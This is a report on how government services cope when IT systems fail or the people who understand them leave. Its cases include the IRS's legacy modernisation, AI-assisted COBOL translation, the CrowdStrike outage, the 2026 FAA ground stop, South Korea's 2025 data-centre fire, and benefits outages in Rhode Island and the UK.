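The IRS suspended six modernisation projects, including work essential to replacing the Individual Master File, and moved the employees to other tasks. According to the Portland Press Herald, GAO then reported that the target date for replacing the file, previously 2030, was now unknown. In 2024 the IRS put off switching to its new engine for individual taxes until after the 2025 filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The delay kept an untried system out of a filing season, a precaution that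 the managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system did not take, but it also meant the agency had to keep relying on people who knew the old system.

In March 2025, before the tax filing season ended, the IRS paused its modernisation programmes. They cost about $1.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a second GAO report titled *Information Technology* (2025). By June the agency had drafted nine initiatives to replace 23 earlier ones, FedScoop reported.

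Other agencies have the same difficulty. The Department of Agriculture runs a 41-year-old payroll system for itself and other federal agencies, and told GAO in July 2024 that it had no plan to modernise it because it was short of staff. The Indian Health Service runs a patient record system that another agency originally built, and has relied on that agency's programmers. Their expertise is dwindling because the other agency is moving to a new system.

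Agencies face obstacles besides retirement. Several officials blamed a lack of money, and the Department of the Interior dismissed a contractor whose work on a system for dams and power plants was unusable. More maintainers would not have solved those problems, but they would have made it easier to notice early that a contractor's software did not do what the old system did.

### What AI tools do with old code

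Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, now help explain old code, draft documentation for it, and translate it into newer languages. They also help write tests and repair translations that fail them. Mudrovcic likened the explaining tools to a wise old colleague "who knows everything".

Translation is harder, partly because little COBOL is public. Governments and banks keep their programs private, so models are trained on far less COBOL than Java or Python. *SEDCoT* (2026) attributes part of the gap between COBOL translation and translation between mainstream languages to this shortage, and describes the loss of accuracy as severe. It has a model translate a program, generate test cases and then repair the code that fails. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) trains a model on COBOL and compares it with general models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Those two are old models by October 2026, and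 newer ones may well translate better.

Some errors in translated code are hard to catch with tests. Suppose a benefit is 60% of a weekly wage. An ordinary COBOL calculation cuts off fractions of a cent unless the programmer asks for rounding, but a translated version might round. For a wage of $512.48, 60% is $307.488, so the old program pays $307.48 and the new one $307.49. The programs disagree on two in every five possible wages, but they agree on every whole-dollar wage, so a tester who tried only whole-dollar wages would miss the error.

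*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) acknowledges that testing cannot prove a translation correct. Experts can review the code, but they are scarce, and the translation tools are meant to reduce the need for them. A second language model can judge the translation, but such models often lack knowledge of the IBM software that surrounds COBOL on a mainframe, which makes their judgments less reliable.

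*IRONPROOF* (2026) proposes a stricter check. A program built on fixed rules, not a language model, translates the COBOL into Python. A solver, which reasons about all possible inputs at once, then either proves the two versions equivalent or produces an input on which they differ, such as a wage of $512.48 in the benefit example. A language model can then try to repair the translation, and the solver checks it again. This catches rare differences that testing may miss, but the proof covers only the researchers' formal representation of the COBOL. If that representation misstates how the mainframe behaves, the Python could match it and still differ from the real system.

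A solver also cannot determine whether the old result was right. The law may require cutting off the fraction of a cent, or a programmer in 1975 may have forgotten to specify rounding, in which case an exact translation would reproduce the mistake.

### Restored understanding or a new dependence

AI may restore some of the lost understanding. In the widows' case, a maintainer could ask a tool to find every program that reads the region field, which might take a person weeks. The maintainer could then discover that region 7 occurs only in widows' records, which would be a strong clue. A good description of a system could help new staff learn it faster, and once the system is in Java, an agency can recruit from a much larger group of programmers.

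But the reason for a rule is often not in the code. Nobody wrote down the 1978 exemption, so a model can only guess at it, and a fluent wrong guess could mislead a newcomer more than having no documentation would. The best time to use these tools is while the old maintainers are still at work and can correct the drafts, because nobody will be able to confirm the documentation after they leave.

The type of translation also affects who can maintain the result. *SEDCoT* argues that readability matters more than correctness alone when people have to work on the translated code afterwards, as they usually do when replacing legacy software, and that language models write more natural code than rule-based translators. An agency that pays pensions needs code that is both correct and readable. Rule-based output is easier to trust, but it may keep COBOL's structure in Java syntax, so that a young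 Java programmer can read each line without seeing what the code is for.

Whether the agency's dependence simply shifts to the vendor's model depends largely on what it does with its staff. Staff who use the tools to learn the system end up better able to check it than before. But if managers treat the tools as a reason to let the last experts go, the agency will need the vendor's model to explain its own payments and will have nobody to notice when the explanation is wrong. An agency can test its staff by giving them a sample of payments on which the old and new systems disagree and asking them to say which is right, using the law and the files but not the tools.

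The IRS risks the second outcome. It paused modernisation in March 2025, partly to evaluate AI technology (The Star, *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology*, 2025). Over the following months it lost much of its IT department, including dozens of people responsible for designing and overseeing AI (Government Executive, *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*, 2026).

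## Hours without computers: the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the 2026 US flight stop

Over many years, an agency can lose the people who understand its systems without much visible harm, but in an outage it has to respond within minutes with the staff and tools it has. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers worldwide, and public services switched to paper or closed. On 13 November 2026 an overloaded network disrupted radio and radar at most of the centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. Controllers landed about 3,500 aircraft safely, but almost no flights took off for nearly five hours.

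### Repairing computers one at a time

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error stops the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a faulty configuration file. Computers that loaded the file crashed, restarted, loaded it again and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows.

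CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Someone had to start each machine in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart the machine. If the disk was encrypted, that person usually had to type in a 48-digit key first, which was different for every machine.

The repair was easy but slow. If an agency had 5,000 crashed computers and each took 15 minutes, the work came to

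5,000 × 0.25 = 1,250 hours

which is five ten-hour days for 25 technicians. An agency with fewer support staff needed longer, and one that kept its recovery keys only on a crashed server had to repair the server first.

### Paper, phones and closed counters

Public services coped better when they could do more of their work without a central record. In England, the outage took down software that more than half of family doctors' practices use for patient records and appointments. NHS England, which runs the health service, told patients that practices were using paper records and handwritten prescriptions, and that the phones still worked. Doctors could therefore examine patients and prescribe, but without the allergy records and test results they normally see on screen. The software was back within days, though the doctors' union warned that practices would need time to catch up.

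Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled that day's non-urgent operations and appointments but kept its emergency departments open. In Alaska, the state police told residents that many emergency call centres were not working properly and gave them other numbers to ring. A dispatcher whose phone and radio still work can write down an address, send a crew and track it on a whiteboard, but this becomes risky when there are more calls than one person can follow.

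Offices that mainly read and change central records had much less to fall back on. The Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public that day, Texas closed its driving licence offices, and Maryland's courts closed except for emergencies. A clerk can accept a licence application on paper, but even with more rehearsal could not check the applicant's driving record or issue the card.

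### An overload that spread through a backup line

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. Airport towers direct take-offs and landings, approach controls guide aircraft near airports, and 22 en-route centres handle flights in between. When controllers hand over a flight, the aircraft appears on the next controller's radar screen and the pilot then starts talking to that controller, according to Bohrer and d'Innocenzio's *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*. The centres reach pilots through distant radio transmitters, so they depend on a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris runs for the FAA.

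The contractor was replacing the network's copper lines with fibre and installing new routers. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that FAA head Bryan Bedford presented to Congress in December.

1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed and suspended the work.
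2. He tried again on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.
4. The flood spread to the en-route centres, where radio and radar became unstable.

The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two kinds of router. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made the older routers, said L3Harris had put the new ones in the wrong part of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on. The maker of the new routers said they had worked as L3Harris configured them.

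The FAA had been replacing the routers in stages. L3Harris had told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers in a programme of more than 3,600, and that only 69 of them were operational. The staged replacement did not contain the failure, because old and new routers shared one network, and a fault at one site reached 17 of the 22 centres.

### Safety at the price of volume

The disruption began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern Time. The FAA's command centre, which manages traffic nationally, ordered all departing aircraft to stay on the ground. According to Daleo's *FAA Orders National Ground Stop*, this was the second nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A ground controller in Seattle told a Southwest Airlines pilot about the order soon after 3.30 p.m. Another pilot asked whether "national" meant Reagan National Airport in Washington or the whole country.

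Stopping departures reduces controllers' work quickly. If every flight lasted two hours and the 3,500 aircraft in the air were spread evenly along their journeys, 1,750 would land every hour, and normally another 1,750 would take off to replace them. Without departures, 1,750 would remain in the air after one hour and none after two. Real flights vary in length, and the command centre dealt with incoming international flights case by case, so the number would have fallen more slowly. Still, each landing left controllers with fewer aircraft to handle, so they could give each one more attention when a radio channel failed.

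During the flight stop, the FAA could turn away new work. Life-saving, law enforcement and military flights continued, according to Business Standard. A claims office in an outage might similarly keep serving its poorest claimants, but it cannot turn away new work, because people keep losing their jobs or falling ill and the backlog grows.

Airlines and passengers bore the cost. Business Standard's figures come mostly from the FAA and the Associated Press.

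| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Departures halted | From about 3.30 p.m. to 8.15 p.m. |
| Flights cancelled on 13 November | 12,462, not all because of the stop |
| Flights diverted | At least 827, of which 670 returned to their starting airport |
| Flight operations resumed that evening | More than 8,000 |
| Flights cancelled or delayed on Sunday 15 November | More than 11,500 |

Aircraft and crews were still out of position after the order was lifted. On the Sunday, airlines cancelled about 5.2% of scheduled flights, compared with an average of 3.4% before the stop, according to WSKG's *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026). On a day with 26,000 flights, that is roughly 470 extra cancellations. Officials expected schedules to recover by late Sunday or early Monday, more than two days after a stop that lasted less than five hours.

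The New Republic's *Team Trump Actually Made the FAA Disaster Way Worse Than Necessary* (2026) relays a reporter's account that several controllers thought the nationwide stop was unnecessary. Their names and workplaces are not public, and a controller at one of the five unaffected centres would have seen little reason to stop. But Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, described the failure to Bohrer and d'Innocenzio as a "rolling outage" that might hit one centre, clear up and then hit another, so a flight that left a working centre could have reached a failing one an hour later. The FAA might have managed with a smaller stop once it knew where the fault was, but it did not know that for hours.

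### Why controllers could still do this

Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout the 2026 flight stop, so it shows how controllers handle patchy equipment, not how they would work without any. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists further backups if voice radio fails, including text messages, satellite links and coloured lights shone from a tower. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor quoted by Bohrer and d'Innocenzio, said that pilots can also talk to each other and see nearby aircraft on their onboard equipment.

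The controllers knew how to use the equipment that still worked. Nick Daniels, who leads their union and worked as a controller for 27 years, explained the method in KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026). When a frequency cuts in and out, the controller finds a nearby colleague whose frequency still reaches the aircraft and moves the pilot to it, which gives the colleague one more aircraft to watch.

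This differs little from the work controllers do all day. They use radar and radio to pass flights to one another, keep them apart and decide which goes first. Unlike staff in the hypothetical claims office, who never see most claims, controllers look at every aircraft, so they use their emergency skills on ordinary shifts. This is probably the main reason the fallback worked, though Daniels has an interest in crediting his members, and investigators have not yet published a full account of what happened in the control rooms.

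The FAA also had someone with the authority to stop departures, and a written procedure for doing so. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* tells the command centre to confer, if time permits, with the affected facilities and airspace users before lifting a national stop, and to plan the release of the waiting traffic. In Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, the head of collections had no power to stop a collection.

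Controllers can also fall back on paper flight progress strips, which stay readable when the network fails, though this fallback may not last. The strips record an aircraft's identity, type, assigned altitude, departure point and destination, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. Parts of the US system still use paper strips, but the FAA counts replacing them with digital ones as progress. Digital strips can update automatically and reach the next controller at once.

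The number of controllers is a weaker point. Daniels said there were about 11,000 certified controllers when there should be about 14,000, and that most work ten hours a day, six days a week. The FAA's estimate of how many it needs differs from the union's. During the government shutdown of late 2025, between 20% and 40% of controllers were absent. The FAA responded by cutting traffic at 40 major airports, by 4% at first and then moving towards 10%, as Fox 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) recounts. Then too it reduced traffic to protect safety, although the equipment was working.

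### Exercises for a different failure

Controllers also rehearse, though much less often than they do their ordinary work. FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024), the order in force, covers developing and exercising contingency plans at air traffic facilities. One version of the order, whose date is unclear, set out a yearly routine in which the FAA's command centre rehearsed a complete loss of its own service, unless a real one had occurred. En-route centres took part in table-top exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario without changing live traffic.

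Auditors have doubted the quality of this practice. After a fire disabled the Chicago en-route centre in 2014, the inspector general made seven recommendations, listed in its *Audit Reports*, including more realistic annual exercises. The FAA's revised plan aimed to restore 90% of capacity at the 30 largest airports within 24 hours of a major disruption. But according to AIN's *DOT Watchdog* (2017), the inspector general found that facilities were not yet fully prepared, partly because controllers lacked training. Controllers told investigators they had received no refresher training on working without radar, the Daily Herald reported. These findings are almost ten years old and the FAA may have improved since, but they make it hard to credit the landings of November 2026 mainly to drills.

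Contingency plans were also designed for a different scenario, in which one centre fails and its neighbours take over its airspace. The inspector general's 2017 report, *Although FAA Has Taken Steps To Improve Its Operational Contingency Plans*, recommended plans of this kind for flights over the oceans. With 17 of 22 centres unstable at unpredictable moments, there were few neighbours to rely on. Controllers had more relevant practice from real faults. In April 2025 those handling Newark's traffic lost radar and radio for 90 seconds, and in September 2026 a severed cable in New Jersey knocked out the main and backup circuits of a regional radar facility.

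Canada's Phoenix pay system is a clearer example of an unrehearsed fallback, because its managers never tested their contingency plan. The offices that closed in July 2024 are a poorer comparison with air traffic control, because controllers needed only a working radio and some radar, while licence clerks needed the database.

### Slow to find the fault

The network's operators did worse than the controllers. Cisco reported that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by taking too long to detect the instability, and an FAA employee helped locate the source hours after the trouble began, according to The Wall Street Journal. The FAA therefore had strong operating capacity in its control rooms but relied on a contractor for much of its ability to check the network that served them. It has paid L3Harris and its predecessor more than $7 billion since 2002.

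A similar failure occurred in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic and delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. An FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had also failed. The 2026 failure was obvious to controllers, as Bainbridge had advised failures should be, but tracing their faltering radios to a router in Arkansas took far longer.

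The FAA has since switched off a suspect function on about 60 routers and paused new installations of that model. These steps reduce the risk of a repeat but keep the FAA on the old network for longer. Bedford said the old network's replacement was already late.

### A worrying pattern or a bad week

The ground stop came in the middle of a run of failures. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026), a Reuters report, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* describe these:

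| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | What failed | The operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 | Microsoft | Email and other services | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under load |
| Friday 13 | FAA | Radio and radar at 17 centres | A faulty router installation (preliminary) |
| Monday 16 | United Airlines | Internal technology; about 150 flights delayed | – |
| Monday 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking services | A software bug |
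| Tuesday 17 | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| Tuesday 17 | Marriott | A major outage | – |
| Tuesday 17 | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

Several experts doubted that so many failures were a coincidence. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, told the Los Angeles Times that six incidents across different kinds of infrastructure were becoming "alarming". T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called pure coincidence statistically improbable and suspected a shared supplier, update or AI system. Herbert Lin of Stanford, however, considered a common agent very unlikely, though he did not rule it out.

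Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was less worried. His team had compared the week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks, and he said outages "were up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026).

The two sides were measuring different things. Suppose there are normally 1,000 outages a week, most of them small. Six extra large ones would raise the count by only 0.6%, which would not look significant, yet six large failures in a week might still be very unusual. Karas gave no figures, and he spoke on 18 November about "last week". If he meant the week that ended on Sunday 15 November, his analysis left out the five failures on 16 and 17 November. Marlin's claim of improbability is also incomplete, because he did not say how many large outages occur in a normal week. Reporters also look harder for outages after a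 national flight stop, and a fault that delays 150 United flights might otherwise have received little notice. Karas's analysis is good evidence against a general collapse of US networks, but little evidence against a cluster of large failures.

Some of the failures may share a cause that involves no attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patches for a software flaw that someone had discovered with AI the month before. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI finds flaws so fast that organisations have to patch many old systems at once. Such patching would explain failures after maintenance, but it does not fit the ground stop well, since the Arkansas work was part of replacing copper lines. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the FAA's own AI tool, SMART, had played no part.

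The other suspicion was that employers had dismissed technical staff too quickly. The FAA lost staff in the job cuts that Elon Musk drove in 2025, Microsoft had offered buyouts to a quarter of its workforce a month before its outage, and United had cut managers as it adopted AI. Reuters found no evidence that job losses at any of these organisations led to the disruptions. Liz Fong-Jones, a labour organiser who has worked on software resilience for 20 years, made the more limited argument that part of a system's resilience "comes from people who are experienced with a system", so cuts leave less margin for error.

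Phoenix and the departures from the IRS make her argument plausible, but what is known about 13 November supports it only weakly. A contractor's technician did the faulty work, and an FAA employee helped find it. Staffing could still have mattered in the FAA's supervision of the contractor or at the contractor's operations centre in Florida. The FAA has asked L3Harris whether staff numbers and qualifications there slowed the response. L3Harris says the centre is fully staffed around the clock. Duffy has asked the inspector general to investigate the company's performance.

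## Lost records: South Korea's 2025 government data centre fire

In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre stopped 709 computer systems, some for 95 days, and destroyed the shared work files of about 125,000 civil servants. The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, made public records inaccessible but did not destroy them.

### The fire and the restoration

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for South Korea's ministries, with its main one in Daejeon. After a fire at a private data centre in 2022, NIRS recognised the danger of keeping lithium-ion batteries beside servers and decided to move the Daejeon centre's batteries to the basement. On 26 September 2025, a battery on the fifth floor caught fire during that move.

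The fire destroyed 96 systems, and operators shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). On 9 October the government corrected the total from 647 to 709, as The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported, so it had been working from an incomplete list of stopped systems for almost two weeks.

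Most of the timeline below comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the reform plan of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The October counts come from two articles in The Asia Business Daily, *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* and *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Systems restored |
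|---|---|---|
| 26 September, about 8.15 p.m. | Fire starts in a fifth-floor server room | – |
| 27 September | Operators finish shutting down every system at 6.20 a.m.; the fire is out at 6 p.m. | – |
| 28 September, 8 p.m. | Restoration begins | – |
| 2 October | The government says the shared drive is lost | 110 |
| 17 October | Half the systems are running | 357 |
| 14 November | Every system staying in Daejeon is running | 693 |
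| 30 December | The last of 16 systems moved to a centre in Daegu are running | 709 |

Three days after the fire, a vice minister expected to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems within a month, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025). The undamaged machines could not restart immediately either, because the lower floors needed their cooling restored and technicians had to clean dust from equipment near the burned room.

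The outage began just before Chuseok, the autumn holiday. It disrupted the post, the 119 emergency line and public warnings, according to Lee (2025) in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*. It also disrupted mobile identity cards, the Government24 services portal, cremation bookings and the site where companies bid for public contracts, according to the Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The destroyed systems included the national portal for petitions and complaints.

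### What officials could do by hand

Immigration officers had the easiest workaround. Visitors could not enter their Korean address on the electronic arrival card, so officers at the counters checked it and typed it in until the address service returned on 29 September, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). Civil servants who had lost their email used private messaging apps.

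The disease control agency lost the system through which doctors and laboratories report infections. It took reports of the most dangerous diseases through its telephone hotline. For diseases that doctors must report within a day, it set up forms on a commercial website within 24 hours, and local health centres filled them in from notifications sent by phone or fax. After the system came back on 28 October, the agency compared its figures with those from the forms. For 21 diseases, the forms had counted 3,913 cases and the restored system 4,098, a gap of about 4.5%. For hepatitis C, the gap was 13%. Laboratories probably confirmed some of the missing cases later.

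This worked because neither task depended much on records made years earlier. A new infection report contains nearly everything the agency needs, and the visitor at the immigration counter knew the address.

### Why knowing the rules is not enough

Suppose a survivor's pension requires a marriage of at least one year and ten years of contributions by the spouse who died. A widow can bring her marriage certificate to the counter, but the record of contributions is in the agency's database, and few families keep decades of payslips. Without that record, a caseworker who knows the rule still cannot tell whether to pay her, or how much.

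The caseworker can pay a flat sum now and correct it later if the database will return in a month. If the records no longer exist, there will never be anything to correct it against, so the agency has to take the widow's word, refuse her, or reconstruct the contributions from employers and tax offices.

South Korea recovered most of its databases, so for most services the problem was delay. The exception was G-Drive, the online storage where central government officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes for 125,000 users, or

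858,000 ÷ 125,000 ≈ 6.9 gigabytes each

The interior ministry said it had not backed up G-Drive because its storage was large and slow. Final versions survived because officials also store documents submitted for approval in a separate system called Onnara.

Suppose an official rejected the widow's claim in 2022. The signed decision would be in Onnara, but the calculation and the note of a phone call in which she mentioned her husband's second employer might have been only on G-Drive. If she challenged the decision, the office could show what it had decided but perhaps not why, and a reviewer could not see that it had overlooked an employer. Losing working files while keeping the final documents therefore harms an agency's ability to check its decisions more than its ability to operate.

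The ministries that relied most on the shared drive lost the most. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work there and nothing on office computers. One of its staff told a Korean newspaper that eight years of work had disappeared, according to PC Gamer's *Data center fire in South Korea*. Officials elsewhere who had kept copies on their own computers, which records managers usually discourage, would have had some of their work left.

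Nobody has published a count of the hours spent replacing the files. If each user needed three eight-hour days, and a working year has 1,500 hours, the work would come to

125,000 × 24 ÷ 1,500 = 2,000 staff-years

The government's auditors put the total damage from the fire at about 351 billion won (roughly $260 million). Of this, 249 billion won was for lost work data, officials' lost productivity and the public's lost time. Buildings and equipment accounted for less than a third of the total.

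### What the auditors found

South Korea's government auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings on 7 September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the contractors had illegally passed the battery work to two companies not registered for electrical work. The two companies' workers switched off only one of eight circuit breakers and did not insulate the cables properly. The auditors presumed that sparks between two battery racks started the fire.

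In 2024, NIRS wrote instructions for a battery fire but left them on one official's computer and never gave them to staff, according to 김, in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. On the night of the 2025 fire, staff did not cut power to the server rooms, although the instructions required it, and they asked firefighters not to use water. NIRS had also refused to let fire inspectors into the server rooms in 2024, including the one that burned.

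Of 690 backup facilities for the Daejeon systems, 237 were in the same room as the original data, so the fire destroyed both copies in some cases. 김 (2026) reports in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* that NIRS had also left bulky, irregular files out of its backups, and the government lost G-Drive and a National Fire Agency data collection as a result. NIRS had chosen what to protect by size, although a large store of files may be impossible to rebuild and a small database easy.

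The auditors also blamed some of the delay on the order in which NIRS restored systems. NIRS had set no target times for recovery and began with the most badly damaged rooms. Of 58 systems that should have come first, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four weeks. Cleaning and repairs would have delayed some of these systems whatever the order, so it is unclear how much delay the lack of priorities caused.

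The board asked for disciplinary action against four people, including the suspension of a team leader. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that police had already booked five people for professional negligence by late October 2025.

### Hungary's paper prescriptions

Hungary had a simpler substitute when a technical fault disabled its electronic health platform, EESZT, which stores patients' documents and handles prescriptions. It was the platform's first failure of such length since its launch in 2017. Alfahír, a Hungarian news site, describes how pharmacies were to treat patients in the meantime:

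| What the patient could show | What the pharmacy could do |
|---|---|
| A paper prescription | Dispense with the usual subsidy |
| A certificate confirming the electronic prescription | Dispense with the usual subsidy |
| Another medical document giving the drug, strength and dose | Dispense at full price |

Paper prescriptions were still legally valid, so doctors and pharmacists needed no new powers. The Interior Ministry, which also runs health care, ordered out-of-hours doctors' offices to provide paper prescriptions. A patient without any certificate could go to one of these offices instead of paying full price, if one was close enough and had a doctor free.

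The system worked without a central database because the patient carried the record and the pharmacist could act on it. Doctors still could not look up documents stored on the platform, such as earlier test results. The opposition party Jobbik cited the outage when it called for in-person service to be kept alongside online service. Prescriptions support its case well, but staff at a counter in Daejeon could not have printed a certificate whose contents were on a failed server.

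### Duplicate centres or manual capacity

South Korea has responded mainly by building duplicate systems. The case for them is strong where volume is high. The hypothetical claims office needed 47.5 days to recover from a five-day outage. If a second centre took over after one hour of an eight-hour day, about 1,200 claims would be delayed, and the restored system would clear them in just over a day.

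The National AI Strategy Committee proposes sorting government systems into four grades. The most critical, such as the register of residents, would run in two places at once and recover within an hour. The disease reporting system, which took 32 days to restore in 2025, would have three to 12 hours to recover. Document approval and budget systems would have one to five days. The lowest grade, which includes websites and internal messaging, would only have a backup stored elsewhere. In October 2026 the interior ministry confirmed the one-hour goal for key systems and the closure of the Daejeon centre (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*).

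Cost explains why only some systems get a full duplicate. For 2026 the plan allots 212 billion won to 13 systems that will run in two places, or about 16.3 billion won each, and 94 billion won to copying the data of 121 others, or about 0.8 billion won each. The lowest grade contains 14,746 of the 15,890 systems in the government and public bodies, or 93%. If one of those fails badly, its office will have the data but no working software until somebody rebuilds it.

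A duplicate system also needs staff who can switch to it. Of the 709 Daejeon systems, 54 had recovery systems, and NIRS used only seven of these after the fire. In an interview for the plan, a former NIRS official said NIRS had about 300 civil servants and some 1,000 contract workers, and struggled to hire good engineers on government pay. The lack of a settled policy was another obstacle. In March 2024, one agency asked for a recovery system for its top-grade service, and NIRS told it to wait until the government had settled one.

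In January 2026 critics accused NIRS of dropping offline backups at its Daegu centre to save money. NIRS answered that the companies using the centre had turned down free space for tapes, according to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화*. They preferred to copy data continuously to another centre, because staff usually carry tapes away only every few weeks and a disaster could wipe out a month's data. Continuous copying protects better against fires, but it also reproduces a mistaken deletion almost at once unless older versions are kept, and attackers who get into the main system may reach the copy too. An offline tape would survive both, though its data could be a month old.

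The failures covered so far call for different protection.

| Failure | Duplicate centre | Older copy kept offline | Manual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at one site, as in Daejeon | Restores service quickly | Saves most records, restores no service | Covers urgent cases whose facts people can supply |
| Faulty update, as with CrowdStrike | Fails too if it receives the same update | Little help, since the data are intact | Covers work that needs no central record |
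| Wrong rules, as in Michigan | Repeats the wrong decisions | No help | Corrects them if staff may overrule the software |
| Bad records, as in Denmark | Copies the errors | Helps only if the copy predates the errors | Corrects them slowly, case by case |
| Deletion or sabotage | May copy the damage | Restores all but recent records | Replaces only what people can prove again |

Duplicate data centres are the better safeguard against fire, and the money South Korea is spending on them would buy little protection if it went to clerks instead. But duplicate centres do nothing to prevent slower failures like those in Michigan and Denmark.

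The committee grades a system partly on whether the service has a substitute when the system is down. An agency that abolishes its paper procedure may therefore push its system into a higher grade, where the duplicate costs far more. Estimates of the savings from closing the counter should account for that cost.

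## Benefits offices without their systems: Rhode Island in 2024 and the United Kingdom in 2026

Benefits agencies have little room for delay because many of the people they serve have no other income. Rhode Island has twice had to manage without a working benefits system, after a software launch in 2016 and after a data breach in December 2024. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took down its online services because of an attack. The DWP reported that regular payments continued, so the disruption mainly affected people making a new claim or reporting a change.

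### Rhode Island cuts staff, then returns to paper

Rhode Island, a state of about 1.1 million people, uses one computer system for food aid, cash assistance, childcare subsidies and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state launched the system, built by the consultancy Deloitte, in September 2016. Shortly before the launch, the state laid off dozens of staff at its Department of Human Services, much as Canada had done with its pay advisors, because it expected the software to reduce their work.

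The new system was slow and made mistakes. People queued for hours at department offices, and thousands of applications missed their deadlines. Federal rules give a state 30 days to decide an ordinary application for food aid and seven days if the household is in urgent need. The American Civil Liberties Union sued over the delays in December 2016. The state settled and promised to meet the deadlines but kept missing them. A judge then appointed a special master, an outsider who oversees compliance for the court. The department's director left in January 2017, and the state began hiring caseworkers again.

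Eight years later, attackers breached the same system, by then called RIBridges. The state ordered Deloitte to shut it down on 13 December 2024, after the company found malicious code in it. The breach exposed the data of about 650,000 people, more than half the state's population. New applicants had to use paper forms, and the system came back in stages from January 2025.

Paper works fairly well for new food aid applications. Under federal rules, a household can start an application with a name, an address and a signature, and benefits normally run from the day the office receives it. A family that applies on paper can therefore still be owed the full amount, though the money may arrive late. Renewals are harder because the caseworker needs to compare the family's current income with a record in the system that is down.

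Somebody also has to type every paper form into the restored system. Suppose a department receives 200 forms a day for 30 working days, and each takes 15 minutes to enter:

200 × 30 × 0.25 = 1,500 hours

That is a year's work for one person before anyone decides a claim, and it falls on the caseworkers who also handle new applications.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most British benefits. On the evening of 26 November 2026 it detected what it called suspicious activity and switched off its online services. It first called this a cyber incident, then confirmed two days later that someone had tried to gain unauthorised access, according to *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026).

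| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 26 November, 9 p.m. | The DWP takes down its online services |
| Friday 27 November | Online claims are impossible; the DWP notifies the data protection regulator |
| Saturday 28 November | The DWP confirms a deliberate attack; its helplines are closed for the weekend |
| Sunday 29 November | Services remain offline; the DWP announces extra phone staff |
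| Monday 30 November | The extra staff start work on the first payday since Friday |
| Wednesday 2 December | The Universal Credit website returns, with intermittent access |
| Thursday 3 December | A minister tells parliament that the DWP has made no estimate of the cost |

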